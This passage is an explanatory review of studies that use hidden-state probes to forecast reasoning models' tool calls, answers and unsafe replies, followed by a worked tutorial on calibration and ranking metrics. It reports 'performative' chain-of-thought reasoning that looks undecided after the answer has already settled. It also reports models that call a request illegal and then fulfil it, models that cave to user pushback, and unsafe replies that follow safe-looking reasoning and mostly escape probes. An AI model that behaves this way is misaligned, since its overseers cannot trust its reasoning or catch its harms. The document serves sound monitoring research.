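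Gong and colleagues then averaged the differences between the paired states to get a direction. Adding it once, without scaling it, raised the call rate on held-out "discuss" prompts from 0 to 100 per cent, and subtracting it on the "write" prompts cut the rate from 100 per cent to 0. The direction worked equally well for web searches, database queries and emails after they adjusted its length for each.

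The vector had less control over realistic conversations. Gong and colleagues applied it to customer-service dialogues of roughly 5,000 to 16,000 tokens, with 16 to 43 tools available. Subtracting it stopped 36.7 per cent of calls, and adding it induced calls on 70.0 per cent of turns that would have been text. A random vector of the same length flipped at most 1.5 per cent of decisions, so the vector clearly influences calls outside the word pairs. Across seven models, the average of the two flip rates ranged from 48 to 85 per cent.

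With the full prompt, the average probability of a tool call was 0.85 for neutrally worded requests and 0.004 for "discuss"-type requests. Removing the instructions on how to format a tool call brought both probabilities close to zero. The formatting instructions create a strong tendency to call, and verbs like "discuss" suppress it. Switching off the five internal features that contributed most to the suppression restored calls on 25.5 per cent of the "discuss"-type prompts. This matters for forecasting because changing the surrounding instructions can greatly shift the probability of a call even when the user's request stays the same.

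Steering gives stronger evidence than a correlation that the direction can affect the outcome. It doesn't show when the model normally makes its decisions, or that they depend mainly on that direction. Gong and colleagues studied the step just before the action in a model that wasn't reasoning, so their result can't show whether a decision comes before reasoning.

Controls also vary in how reassuring they are. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) trained probes to predict a model's final answer before it began reasoning, then steered the model along the probe directions. This always flipped more answers than steering in orthogonal directions, but orthogonal steering also had a noticeable effect, and both flip rates were low in a reasoning model. Failed steering isn't conclusive either. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026), which studies correctness probes, cautions that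 a direction that predicts well may not be the best one for steering.

### Final answers on easy and hard questions

Multiple-choice questions let researchers follow a forecast through the whole chain of thought. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma et al., 2026) did this with two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. The questions came from MMLU-Redux, a cleaned-up set of exam questions from 57 subjects, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. The target was the option the model eventually chose, whether or not it was correct.

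They compared three ways to identify that option from an unfinished chain of thought. An attention probe pooled the hidden states up to that point. In forced answering, they cut the reasoning short and made the model answer immediately. A monitor, another language model, read the text so far and named the option the reasoning seemed committed to, if any.

On the exam questions, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the start, while the monitor matched their accuracy only later. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 responses, the probe's confidence in one option was at least 90 per cent throughout. In one case, the model wrote that it needed to recall what "New World Order" meant, then went through all four options three times, but the probe's confidence did not change. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative, because the text reads as though the model were still undecided.

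On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues compared how fast the probe's and the monitor's accuracy grew over the reasoning. For DeepSeek-R1, the two rates differed by 0.417 on the exam questions and by 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The contrast between the datasets was much smaller for GPT-OSS, whose rates differed by 0.435 on the exam questions and by 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond.

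The probes were trained only on exam questions, so some of their weakness on GPQA-Diamond could come from poor transfer. But forced answering, which needs no training, showed the same gradual rise. Even at the start of the reasoning, at least one of the two methods identified DeepSeek-R1's eventual answer for about 60 per cent of the questions. Two independent random guesses would do so for 44 per cent.

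The type of probe made a large difference. Averaged over all positions in DeepSeek-R1's responses to exam questions, the attention probe was right 88 per cent of the time and a linear probe on single tokens only 32 per cent, barely above the 28 per cent or so expected from guessing. Boppana and colleagues explain that the model doesn't maintain its answer at every token, so a probe has to find the tokens that contain it. The task was easier for Esakkiraja and colleagues' linear probes, because each was used at a single position and predicted a yes/no outcome.

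A flexible probe might also compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the model. To rule this out, Boppana and colleagues trained an attention probe on random labels, and it scored at chance. This is weak evidence, because no probe trained on random labels could predict real answers to new questions, however much computation it did. The success of forced answering is better evidence, because it shows that the model could already produce the answer from that point.

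Whether a question is easy depends on the model. The same kind of probe averaged 55 per cent on a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, 73 per cent on a 32-billion-parameter one, and 88 per cent on DeepSeek-R1 itself. Boppana and colleagues also provide calibration curves, which Esakkiraja and colleagues don't. For DeepSeek-R1, the probe's confidence closely followed its accuracy on both datasets, but the GPT-OSS probe was overconfident on GPQA-Diamond.

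In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) looked for the point in each response where the answer settles. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence, made the model answer, and recorded its confidence in that answer. They call the sentence with the largest jump in confidence the "commitment boundary". They tested three models on competition mathematics, logic puzzles and GPQA-Diamond.

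Every response has a largest jump in confidence, so the evidence that the change is abrupt is the jump's size. For GPT-OSS-20B, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times as big as the second largest, and most confidence values were close to either the starting level or the final one. The jump came after 13 to 23 per cent of the reasoning in Gemma 4 and 43 to 68 per cent in GPT-OSS-20B. Its timing depended more on the model than on the dataset.

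The gradual rise in accuracy on GPQA-Diamond could still come from abrupt changes in single responses. If the model settles on an answer suddenly in each response, but at a different point each time, the average over many responses will rise smoothly. Boppana and colleagues' accuracy curves are averages over many responses, so they can't show whether the model reaches any particular answer gradually.

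The two studies also used different questions. Scalena and colleagues discarded responses to questions the model could answer correctly without reasoning, and responses in which reasoning raised its confidence by less than 0.5. This excludes most of the cases that Boppana and colleagues call performative. The boundary positions therefore come from questions on which reasoning made a difference, and would presumably be earlier on average if the easy questions were included.

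To test whether the text after the boundary matters, Scalena and colleagues altered numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning on competition problems. When they changed 20 per cent of the numbers before the boundary, the model kept its answer in 61 per cent of runs, compared with 95 per cent when they changed the same share after it. When they changed 50 per cent, the model kept its answer in 27 per cent of runs for changes before the boundary and 72 per cent for changes after it.

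Scalena and colleagues conclude that the later reasoning has little or no influence on the answer, but their comparison is uneven. When they altered the later text, the intact reasoning that had led to the answer was still in the model's context. When they altered the earlier text, they removed everything after it, so the model had no later text to help it recover. Heavily corrupting the later text also changed 28 per cent of answers, so that text must have some influence. They acknowledge that a forced answer may differ from the one the model would have reached if left to continue.

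They also trained attention probes to detect whether the model currently had no answer, a temporary one or its final one. These probes predict whether the answer will change, not which answer it will be. On held-out mathematics problems, they signalled a final answer within a few sentences of the point where it became final in 92 per cent of responses for GPT-OSS-20B, 98 per cent for Qwen3-14B and 62 per cent for Gemma 4. They rarely identified the exact sentence.

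### Changed answers and unsafe replies

Models often change an answer when a user simply asks them to think again. In *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025) studied these changes in Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, on multiple-choice mathematics problems. They repeated the same follow-up over several turns and trained a linear probe on the last token's hidden state to predict whether the next answer would differ. The answer changed in half of the examples, so guessing gives an accuracy of 0.50.

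When the follow-up was "Think again", the probe scored 0.88 to 0.89 from layer 3 onward. When it was "You are wrong", the probe scored between 0.51 and 0.58 from layer 5 onward. The model changed its answer too rarely after "Are you sure?" to test the probe on that follow-up. He et al. call these scores accuracy in some places and predicted probabilities in others, but accuracy fits their method better.

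The probe's score peaks at layer 3 of a 26-layer model, which suggests that the probe relies on something simple, perhaps the number of turns so far or whether the model had already changed its answer. The study covers one model and one dataset, without error bars, so it suggests only that such forecasts are possible for some follow-ups. A predictor given only the conversation's history would be a useful comparison.

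More evidence supports forecasts of harmful replies. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) gave harmful requests to open models with extra training in mathematical reasoning. These models sometimes wrote that a request was illegal but then fulfilled it. A linear probe used the hidden states at the end of the reasoning to predict whether the reply would be safe. The researchers scored the probe by F1, which combines the share of its "safe" predictions that were correct with the share of safe replies that it found. A perfect score is 100.

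On three benchmarks, the probe scored 69 to 74 for one 7-billion-parameter model, while the best text-based predictor scored 52 to 65. Human annotators also did worse than the probe on a set of 60 examples, and those who had studied 100 labelled examples did worse than those who hadn't. On two other models, however, a classifier that checked each paragraph of the reasoning for harmful content did better than the probe on a second measure, the area under the precision-recall curve.

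Chan and colleagues then applied the probe to unfinished reasoning. Its F1 rose steadily from about 50 before the reasoning to between 75 and 80 at the end, and they judge that the probe needs about half of the reasoning to predict reliably. Prediction before the reasoning is much weaker here than for tool calls, although the two results use different metrics, F1 and ROC-AUC, which are not directly comparable. They caution that the hidden states may only be correlated with the outcome.

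Chrabąszcz and colleagues studied the same decision in seven reasoning models, using a mix of harmful and harmless requests. Probes that pooled the whole prompt and chain of thought had an average ROC-AUC of about 0.92, compared with 0.72 for probes on the last token alone. Much of that gap depends on the training labels. Some probes were trained only to recognise harmful text in existing datasets, while others were trained on what the model went on to write. Across the seven models, the second kind averaged 0.86 on the last token and 0.96 with pooling.

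The probes trained only to recognise harmful text did nearly as well as those trained on behaviour. For Qwen3-14B, they scored 0.959 and 0.972 respectively with pooling. Training on harmful text saves a lot of labelling, but the similar scores suggest that much of the performance comes from detecting a harmful topic. Probes are most needed when the reasoning looks safe but the reply is harmful, which happened in 3 to 12 per cent of responses, depending on the model and dataset. With the threshold set to allow 5 per cent false alarms, the probes caught only about 40 per cent of these cases.

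Chrabąszcz and colleagues also compared how the two kinds of forecast change as the probe sees more of the reasoning. Forecasts of harmful replies kept improving. Forecasts of mathematical errors, a correctness target, were weaker overall but came close to their peak after only 5 per cent of the reasoning, so how early a forecast peaks is a poor guide to how good it is.

### Do models decide first and reason afterwards?

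Esakkiraja and colleagues interpret their results as evidence that models can encode a choice before they start reasoning in text. But a model that made every choice by reasoning would be just as predictable if the questions were easy.

Suppose a model gets 100 requests, 60 with a suitable tool and 40 without one. For each request, it starts with no preference and chooses only at the end of its reasoning. It calls a tool on 57 of the first group and 2 of the second. A probe that detects only whether a suitable tool is available would be right on 95 requests and have a ROC-AUC of 0.95. That is as high as the scores Esakkiraja and colleagues report, even though the model never decided before reasoning. Their BFCL data similarly combine requests that fit a tool with requests that don't, and they don't compare the probe with a text baseline.

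Reasoning can also be predictable in its details. When Scalena and colleagues sampled several responses to the same mathematics problem, GPT-OSS-20B tended to reach the same temporary answers at similar points in its reasoning. A typical pair of responses shared 71 per cent of the temporary answers that appeared in either. If even the wrong temporary answers recur, a prompt may largely determine the final answer while the model still needs to reason to reach it.

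Experiments that interrupt the reasoning are more informative, because they test whether the model could have answered without it. DeepSeek-R1 could do so on many exam questions, and for those the "decide first" description seems fair. Scalena and colleagues kept only questions that the models couldn't answer correctly until they had reasoned, so the description is wrong for those. Both kinds of question exist for the same models, so neither "decide first" nor its opposite is true of reasoning models in general.

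Boppana and colleagues found another sign that some of the deliberation is real. DeepSeek-R1 backtracked, reconsidered or reported a sudden insight about 0.045 times per step in ordinary responses, but only 0.020 times per step when the probe was confident throughout. Individual reconsiderations did not consistently coincide with shifts in the probe's confidence across models and datasets.

For tool calls, the most direct test of whether the prompt alone determines the decision would be to run each prompt many times with random sampling. The hidden states before the reasoning are identical in every run, so they can't explain any difference between runs. If a model calls the calculator in 7 of 10 runs, the decision depends on something after the prompt, and a pre-generation probe can't be expected to be right on more than about 70 per cent of runs of that prompt. If the model calls it in all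 10, the prompt determined the outcome, although it may have done so through the reasoning. Interrupting the reasoning on those prompts and forcing the model to act at once would show whether it needed the reasoning to reach that decision.

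## How the predictors are scored: ROC-AUC, expected calibration error and Brier score

Suppose a probe gives the following probabilities that a model will call a calculator on each of ten arithmetic prompts. The second row shows what the model then did, with 1 for a call and 0 for no call.

| Probability | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
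| Outcome | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The probe looks useful, but one of its predictions, 0.85, is badly wrong. ROC-AUC, the Brier score and expected calibration error each summarise this table in a single number, and which of two probes scores better can depend on the metric.

### Computing the scores

ROC-AUC compares every prompt that led to a call with every prompt that didn't:

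AUC = (pairs in which the call has the higher probability + half of the ties) / (all pairs)

The five calls and five non-calls form 25 pairs. The calls at 0.95 and 0.90 each score higher than all five non-calls, those at 0.80 and 0.60 each score higher than four, and the one at 0.40 scores higher than three. The call therefore has the higher score in 21 of the 25 pairs, which gives a ROC-AUC of 0.84.

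For probabilities pᵢ and outcomes yᵢ, the Brier score is:

Brier = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A perfect score is 0. The table gives 0.174, and the mistake at 0.85 accounts for about 40 per cent of the total.

Expected calibration error (ECE) needs groups, because a single prompt has an outcome but no observed frequency. The usual method divides the range from 0 to 1 into bins. In each bin k, it takes the gap between the mean probability p̄ₖ and the share of prompts with a call ȳₖ, then weights the gap by the number of prompts nₖ:

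ECE = Σₖ (nₖ/n) |p̄ₖ − ȳₖ|

With five bins of equal width, and a score on a boundary going in the upper bin, the calculation is:

| Bin | Prompts | Mean probability | Share with a call | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.010 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.050 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 2 | 0.475 | 0.50 | 0.005 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 1 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.040 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 4 | 0.875 | 0.75 | 0.050 |

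The expected calibration error is 0.155, but it falls to 0.065 with two bins. The four prompts below 0.5 have a mean predicted probability of 0.25, and one of the four led to a call, so their gap is zero. The 0.065 comes entirely from the other six prompts.

### How the scores come apart

We can see what each score responds to by squaring every probability, or by replacing them all with the base rate of 0.5.

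| Predictor | AUC | Brier | ECE, two bins | ECE, five bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original probe | 0.84 | 0.174 | 0.065 | 0.155 |
| Squared probabilities | 0.84 | 0.191 | 0.111 | 0.169 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0 | 0 |

Squaring the scores keeps the prompts in the same order, so AUC can't change. Afrin and Shihab (2026) state in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* that the same holds for any strictly increasing change to the scores.

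For the same reason, correcting a probe's probabilities need not worsen its ranking. *Calibration of medical diagnostic classifier scores to the probability of disease* rejects the once popular belief that calibration and discrimination (the ability to rank cases) trade off against each other.

A constant predictor that matches the base rate has a perfect ECE but can't tell prompts apart. Afrin and Shihab therefore made the Brier score a primary measure and ECE a secondary one in their study of language models that grade answers, where the target is whether the answer is correct.

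### The ROC curve and its area

ROC stands for receiver operating characteristic. To turn probabilities into yes/no predictions, we pick a threshold and predict a call whenever the probability exceeds it. The true positive rate is the share of calls that we correctly predict, and the false positive rate is the share of non-calls that we wrongly predict to be calls. The ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every threshold.

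For the ten prompts, the threshold starts above 0.95 and drops past one prompt at a time. Each call moves the curve up by 0.2, and each non-call moves it right by 0.2. The curve goes up two steps, right one, up two, right one, up one, then right three. The area under it is 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.84, the same value obtained by counting pairs.

Each rate uses cases from only one class, so AUC doesn't depend on the base rate. If we discarded half of the non-calls at random, the expected AUC would stay the same. This helps when comparing datasets with different base rates, but AUC still depends on which cases each class contains. Suppose we add ten prompts for which no calculator is available, and the probe gives each of them 0.01. All five calls score higher than these ten prompts, so AUC rises to 71/75 (0.95), although the probe is no better on the original prompts. One way to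 remove the effect of such easy cases is to compute AUC within one question.

The indifference to base rate also hides a practical problem when positives are rare. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, compare two sets of 20 cases, one with 10 positives and the other with 5. In both, a classifier has a true positive rate of 0.6 and a false positive rate of 0.4. Its precision, the share of flagged cases that are really positive, falls from 0.6 to 0.33. For a base rate π,

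precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Take a probe that catches 80 per cent of unsafe tool calls and wrongly flags 10 per cent of safe ones. If half of all calls are unsafe, 89 per cent of its warnings are right. If 10 in 1,000 are unsafe, it catches 8 of them and raises 99 false alarms, so only 7.5 per cent are right. These rates give the same point on the ROC curve in both cases.

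Saito and Rehmsmeier recommend plotting precision against recall (the true positive rate). The area under that curve is sensitive to rare positives, but random guessing scores about π, the share of positives, rather than the fixed 0.5 of ROC-AUC, so values are hard to compare between datasets. In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that this area is not generally better than ROC-AUC for choosing between models when classes are unbalanced, and show that it can favour improvements in subgroups where positives are more common. If the threshold is already known, reporting precision and recall at that threshold avoids much of this dispute.

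AUC can also be very imprecise on a small test set. For the ten prompts, the Hanley–McNeil formula, a common approximation, gives a standard error of about 0.13, so a measured AUC of 0.84 is compatible with a true AUC anywhere from roughly 0.6 to nearly 1. The standard error falls to 0.04 with 50 calls and 50 non-calls, and to 0.013 with 500 of each.

The size of the smaller class limits how precisely AUC can be estimated. With 5 calls and 995 non-calls, the standard error is still about 0.11. If a model fails two problems on a 30-problem test set, like the one Lugoloobi and colleagues used for correctness probes, the AUC depends entirely on where those two failures rank.

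### Bins, noise and cancellation in ECE

A probe's ECE depends partly on how its scores are binned. For the ten prompts, it is 0.065 with two equal-width bins, 0.155 with five and 0.295 with ten. It can also depend on which bin includes a score that falls on a boundary. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) puts such a score in the upper bin, which is the rule used here. Putting it in the lower bin changes the five-bin ECE from 0.155 to 0.165.

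Bins can have equal width, or they can have equal mass, so that each holds the same number of cases. Many probes give mostly very high or very low probabilities, which leaves the middle equal-width bins almost empty. Equal-mass bins avoid this, but they can group quite different probabilities together.

A more serious problem is that ECE counts random noise as error. If ten prompts each have a true call probability of 0.7, the model may well make the call for six or eight of them. ECE uses the absolute value of the 0.1 gap, so these random gaps add up instead of cancelling out.

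The ten-prompt table is an extreme example. If its probabilities were exactly right and we drew new outcomes from them many times, the five-bin ECE would average 0.23. The observed value of 0.155 is lower, so it is not evidence that the probe is miscalibrated.

The error that sampling noise adds to ECE shrinks slowly as the test set grows. For a perfectly calibrated probe whose probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a normal approximation gives an expected ten-bin ECE of about 0.07 on 200 prompts and 0.02 on 2,000. Two equally well-calibrated probes can therefore have different ECEs only because one had a smaller test set. Afrin and Shihab used four equal-mass bins on test sets of 24 items, where the same approximation gives 0.13. They consider their ECE values too noisy to interpret except in aggregate.

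Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured this bias by simulating image classifiers whose true calibration error they knew. The usual estimate, with 15 equal-width bins, had its largest bias when the classifier was perfectly calibrated. Equal-mass bins had less bias. Two other estimates improved on the standard one:

- A debiased estimate subtracts the part of the gap that noise is expected to produce. It did better for perfectly calibrated classifiers. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) proposes a correction of this type for ECE, but describes it as a heuristic.
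- A "sweep" estimate uses as many equal-mass bins as possible while the observed frequency still rises from each bin to the next. It did better for miscalibrated classifiers.

The choice of estimate affected which method was judged best when Roelofs and colleagues used ECE to compare three ways of correcting the probabilities of ten image classifiers. The standard estimate led to the same choice as a more careful reference calculation for 3 classifiers, and the sweep estimate did so for 7.

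ECE can also be too low, because errors in opposite directions cancel within a bin. For example, the bin from 0.6 to 0.8 might hold 100 prompts. The probe gives 50 of them a probability of 0.62, and the model calls the calculator on all 50. The probe gives the other 50 a probability of 0.78, and the model calls the calculator on 20. The mean probability and the share of calls are both 0.70, so the bin adds nothing to ECE, even though the probability for each group is 0.38 away from that group's call rate. Narrower bins would reveal these errors but add more noise.

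Expected calibration error doesn't detect errors that cancel out among prompts with the same score, whichever bins are used. Suppose a probe gives 0.7 to every calculator or web search request, but the model calls the calculator for 90 per cent of the calculator requests and the search tool for 50 per cent of the search requests. On an equal mix, the probe looks perfectly calibrated because the model calls a tool 70 per cent of the time. The problem shows up only when calibration is checked separately for each tool.

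### Smooth ECE and the Kuiper statistic

Binning can also make ECE jump when predictions barely change. If half the prompts in a dataset lead to a call, a probe that always predicts 0.5 has an ECE of 0. If the probe instead predicts 0.5001 for the prompts that lead to a call and 0.4999 for the others, two bins separate the calls from the non-calls completely, and ECE rises to almost 0.5.

Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, remove the jump by averaging over neighbouring scores instead of fixed bins. At each point t between 0 and 1, they take a weighted sum of the errors yᵢ − pᵢ, with more weight on predictions close to t. They then add up the absolute values over all t:

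smECE = ∫ |(1/n) Σ K(t, pᵢ)(yᵢ − pᵢ)| dt

K is a bell curve of width σ, reflected at 0 and 1 so that no weight falls outside the range. A wider curve lets more errors cancel, so smECE falls as σ rises. Błasiok and Nakkiran choose the σ at which smECE equals σ, so the user has nothing to tune. In the example above, smECE changes only from 0 to about 0.006. The method also gives a smooth version of the reliability diagram, which plots observed frequency against predicted probability, with bands for sampling error.

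*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) describes a different metric that is also called "smooth ECE". It fixes the width at 0.01 and smooths the outcomes instead of the errors, so values under the two definitions are not comparable.

The Kuiper statistic avoids both bins and smoothing. Sort the predictions from lowest to highest and keep a running total of the errors:

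Cₖ = (1/n) Σ (yⱼ − pⱼ), summed over the k lowest predictions, with C₀ = 0

Kuiper = max Cₖ − min Cₖ

If the probe is well calibrated, the running total stays close to zero. A steady climb means the probabilities in that range are too low, and a steady fall means they are too high. The statistic is the largest total error, in absolute value, over any unbroken range of scores. For the ten prompts, the running total peaks at 0.005 after the call at 0.80 and drops to −0.080 after the mistaken call at 0.85, so the statistic is the difference, 0.085.

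Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions*, give the value to expect from noise alone. On a large test set, a perfectly calibrated predictor averages about

1.6 × (1/n) √(Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ))

This comes to 0.20 for the ten prompts. Ten is too few for the formula to be accurate, but 0.085 is clearly not unusual. For 1,000 prompts with evenly spread probabilities, the expected value is about 0.02.

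They also prove that the Kuiper statistic of a perfectly calibrated predictor shrinks to zero as the test set grows. Binned ECE does not shrink to zero if the bins keep narrowing while the number of cases in each stays bounded. They recommend cumulative methods as the standard, and *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) adopts the Kuiper statistic for this reason.

Errors can also cancel in the Kuiper statistic. If a probe's predictions alternate between too high and too low across many ranges, the running total keeps returning to zero and the statistic stays small. Błasiok and Nakkiran object that neither cumulative methods nor improved binning reliably measures how far the predictions would have to move to become perfectly calibrated. The Kuiper statistic seems better for testing whether there is any miscalibration, because its noise level is known, while smooth ECE is easier to interpret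 as a typical size of error.

The two kinds of measure can give different impressions of real probes. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) trained linear probes to predict whether a language model's verdict on a pair of answers was correct. It compared them with self-consistency, which samples ten verdicts and uses their level of agreement as the confidence. For Llama 8B on the JudgeBench benchmark, the Kuiper statistics were nearly equal, at 0.072 for the probe and 0.077 for self-consistency, but the ECEs were 0.119 and 0.193. The paper's Kuiper calculation multiplies each error by its confidence score, to emphasise confident predictions, so errors at low confidence count for little there but count fully in ECE.

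### Why the Brier score rewards honest probabilities

Suppose the model calls the calculator on a prompt with true probability q, and the probe gives p. The expected Brier score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the probe. The second is zero only when p = q, so an overconfident or underconfident prediction makes the expected score worse. A score with this property is called strictly proper.

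Absolute error does not have this property. If the true probability is q = 0.7, a probe that outputs 0.7 has an expected absolute error of 0.42, while a probe that outputs 1 has an expected absolute error of 0.30, so the overconfident output scores better. With squared error, the expected values are 0.21 for an output of 0.7 and 0.30 for an output of 1.

The log loss used to train probes is also strictly proper, but it has no upper limit when a probe is confidently wrong. If a probe assigns a tool call a probability of one in 100 million and the model makes the call, the log loss is 18.4, while the Brier score can't exceed 1. A few such cases can dominate the average log loss, so the Brier score is a more stable summary, although it barely changes between a predicted probability of one in a hundred and one in a million.

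### Murphy's decomposition

The meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three parts, which help to explain why a probe scores badly. Group together all cases that received the same probability pₖ, and let ȳₖ be the share of calls in each group and ȳ the overall base rate. Then

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- Reliability is Σₖ (nₖ/n)(pₖ − ȳₖ)². This is a calibration error with squared gaps, and despite the name, lower is better.
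- Resolution is Σₖ (nₖ/n)(ȳₖ − ȳ)². It is large when the groups have very different rates of calling, so higher is better.
- Uncertainty is ȳ(1 − ȳ). It depends only on the dataset.

A probe might assign a call probability of 0.9 to 50 prompts, 40 of which lead to a call, and 0.2 to another 50, 10 of which do. The base rate is 0.5, so uncertainty is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The two groups' call rates, 0.8 and 0.2, each differ from the base rate by 0.3, so resolution is 0.3² = 0.09. Only the first group is miscalibrated, by 0.1, so reliability is 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.005. The Brier score is 0.005 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.165.

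Changing 0.9 to 0.8 would lower the Brier score by 0.005, to 0.16. Lowering it further would require separating the prompts better, because changing the probabilities assigned to the same two groups can't improve the score any more. For the base-rate predictor, reliability and resolution are both zero, so its Brier score equals the uncertainty.

Most probes give a different probability to every prompt, so the prompts have to be grouped into bins, which makes the split approximate. With two bins, the three parts for the ten-prompt table add up to 0.215 instead of 0.174, because the calculation leaves out the order of the prompts within each bin.

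### Comparing Brier scores between datasets

The uncertainty term makes raw Brier scores misleading for comparing predictors across datasets. If an event happens 1 per cent of the time, a predictor that always gives it a probability of 0 has a Brier score of 0.01, which looks far better than our probe's 0.174.

*On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2025) gives an example with simulated health data. Predictions of osteoporosis that were 0.1 too high had a median Brier score of 0.064, while predictions of smoking that gave each person's true probability had a median score of 0.168. The worse predictor had the better (lower) score because only 7 per cent of people had osteoporosis, compared with 26.3 per cent who smoked.

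A fairer comparison divides by the score of each dataset's base-rate predictor:

scaled Brier = 1 − Brier / (ȳ(1 − ȳ))

This score is 0 for the base-rate predictor and 1 for a predictor that gives the correct outcome with certainty every time. It correctly ranks the perfect smoking model, at about 0.13, above the biased osteoporosis model, at about 0.02. Our ten-prompt probe scores about 0.3.

Scaling doesn't always make Brier scores comparable across datasets. Hoessly also simulated two datasets with base rates of 50 per cent. In one, the true probabilities were spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the predictions were off by up to 0.2. In the other, the true probabilities clustered nearer 0.5 and the predictions matched them exactly. The flawed predictor had the lower Brier score, 0.179 against 0.200, and scaling can't reverse that order because the base rates are equal. The scaled score measures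 how much of a dataset's uncertainty a predictor removes, and even a perfect predictor can remove less when the true probabilities are near 0.5.

### A score based on decisions

The Brier score treats all thresholds alike, while a user may care about only one. Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *The ACUTE Protocol*, propose a score called expected utility renormalized by the oracle (EURO) for deciding whether to trust a model's output. Their target is correctness. The user trusts an output if its estimated probability of being right exceeds a threshold τ, which reflects how costly a mistake would be:

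EURO(τ) = [(1 − τ) × TP + τ × TN] / [(1 − τ) × P + τ × N]

TP is the number of correct outputs that the user trusts, and TN is the number of wrong outputs that the user rejects. P and N are the total numbers of correct and wrong outputs. A perfect predictor scores 1. At τ = 0.9, rejecting a wrong output counts nine times as much as trusting a correct one.

The formula also works for decision probes. For the ten prompts at τ = 0.5, the probe scores 0.70 and the base-rate predictor 0.50. At τ = 0.8, the probe scores 0.72 and the base-rate predictor 0.80, so a probe that ranks cases well can still be worse than no probe for a particular use. The probe gives three prompts a probability above 0.8, and the false alarm at 0.85 lowers its score more than the two correct predictions raise it.

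Miscalibration can be less harmful than this. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (Feng, Qian and Tang, 2025) describes a weather forecaster that correctly gives a probability of 0 or 100 per cent on 99 per cent of days. On the other days it gives 49 per cent when the true chance is 51 per cent, or the reverse. For every possible decision, this forecaster is at least as useful as a perfectly calibrated one that always gives 50 per cent.

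Subramani and colleagues compare predictors by the area under the EURO curve, which avoids fixing the threshold τ. Their motivating example is a predictor that gives 0.75 to every correct output and 0.25 to every wrong one. It separates the outputs perfectly, yet its ECE is 0.25, worse than the 0 of a predictor that always gives the base rate. This is a strong argument against using ECE alone. However, when the base rate is 0.5, the Brier score already ranks the two correctly, with 0.0625 for the first predictor and 0.25 for the second, and the area under the EURO curve is exactly 1 minus the Brier score. The curve is therefore most useful for its value at particular thresholds.

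Their experiments include a realistic case where the scores disagree. They predicted whether tool calls that models had already written were correct, and averaged the results over six models. A baseline that only adjusted the model's own probability for the call had a smooth ECE of 0.02, while a classifier using late-layer hidden states had 0.07 (lower is better). But the baseline gave nearly every call a probability close to the base rate, and it scored lower than the hidden-state classifier on the area under the EURO curve, at 0.78 compared with 0.87.

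### The ceiling set by the model's own randomness

If a model calls a tool in 70 per cent of runs on every prompt, the best prediction a probe can make before a run is always 0.7. Its expected Brier score is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and its AUC is 0.5 because every prompt is equally likely to lead to a tool call. A researcher who saw these scores might conclude that the hidden states contain no information about the decision, even though the probe predicts it as well as possible.

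In general, let qᵢ be the true probability of a call on prompt i. The lowest achievable Brier score is the average of qᵢ(1 − qᵢ). The highest achievable AUC is

½ + D / (4π(1 − π))

where π is the base rate and D is the average absolute difference between the true probabilities of two randomly chosen prompts. If half of the prompts have q = 0.9 and half have q = 0.1, then D is 0.4, and a perfect predictor has an AUC of 0.90 and a Brier score of 0.09.

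In *Risk prediction for individual patients*, van Dalen (2026) simulated perfect predictors for 100,000 people under several distributions of risk. When the risks formed a bell shape around 50 per cent, the AUC was 0.67 and the Brier score 0.23. Evenly spread risks gave 0.83 and 0.17, and risks concentrated near 0 and 1 gave 0.93 and 0.10. Calling an AUC below 0.7 "poor" therefore makes little sense unless we know how risk is distributed. *Measures and Limits of Models of Fixation Selection* makes the same point about predicting where people look in an image, since no location is certain to be looked at or certain to be missed.

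Van Dalen goes further and suggests that a predictor whose AUC exceeds the ceiling must be inaccurate. That holds only if the predictor has no better information than the ceiling is based on, because q depends on the information available. Suppose a model has a 70 per cent chance of calling a tool when it starts to reason. Halfway through, the chance is 95 per cent in 60 per cent of runs and 32.5 per cent in the rest. The average is still 70 per cent, but the lowest possible Brier score has fallen from 0.21 to about 0.12, and the highest possible AUC has risen from 0.5 to 0.86. When researchers sample the responses, a probe's scores may therefore improve during the reasoning simply because the decision has become less uncertain.

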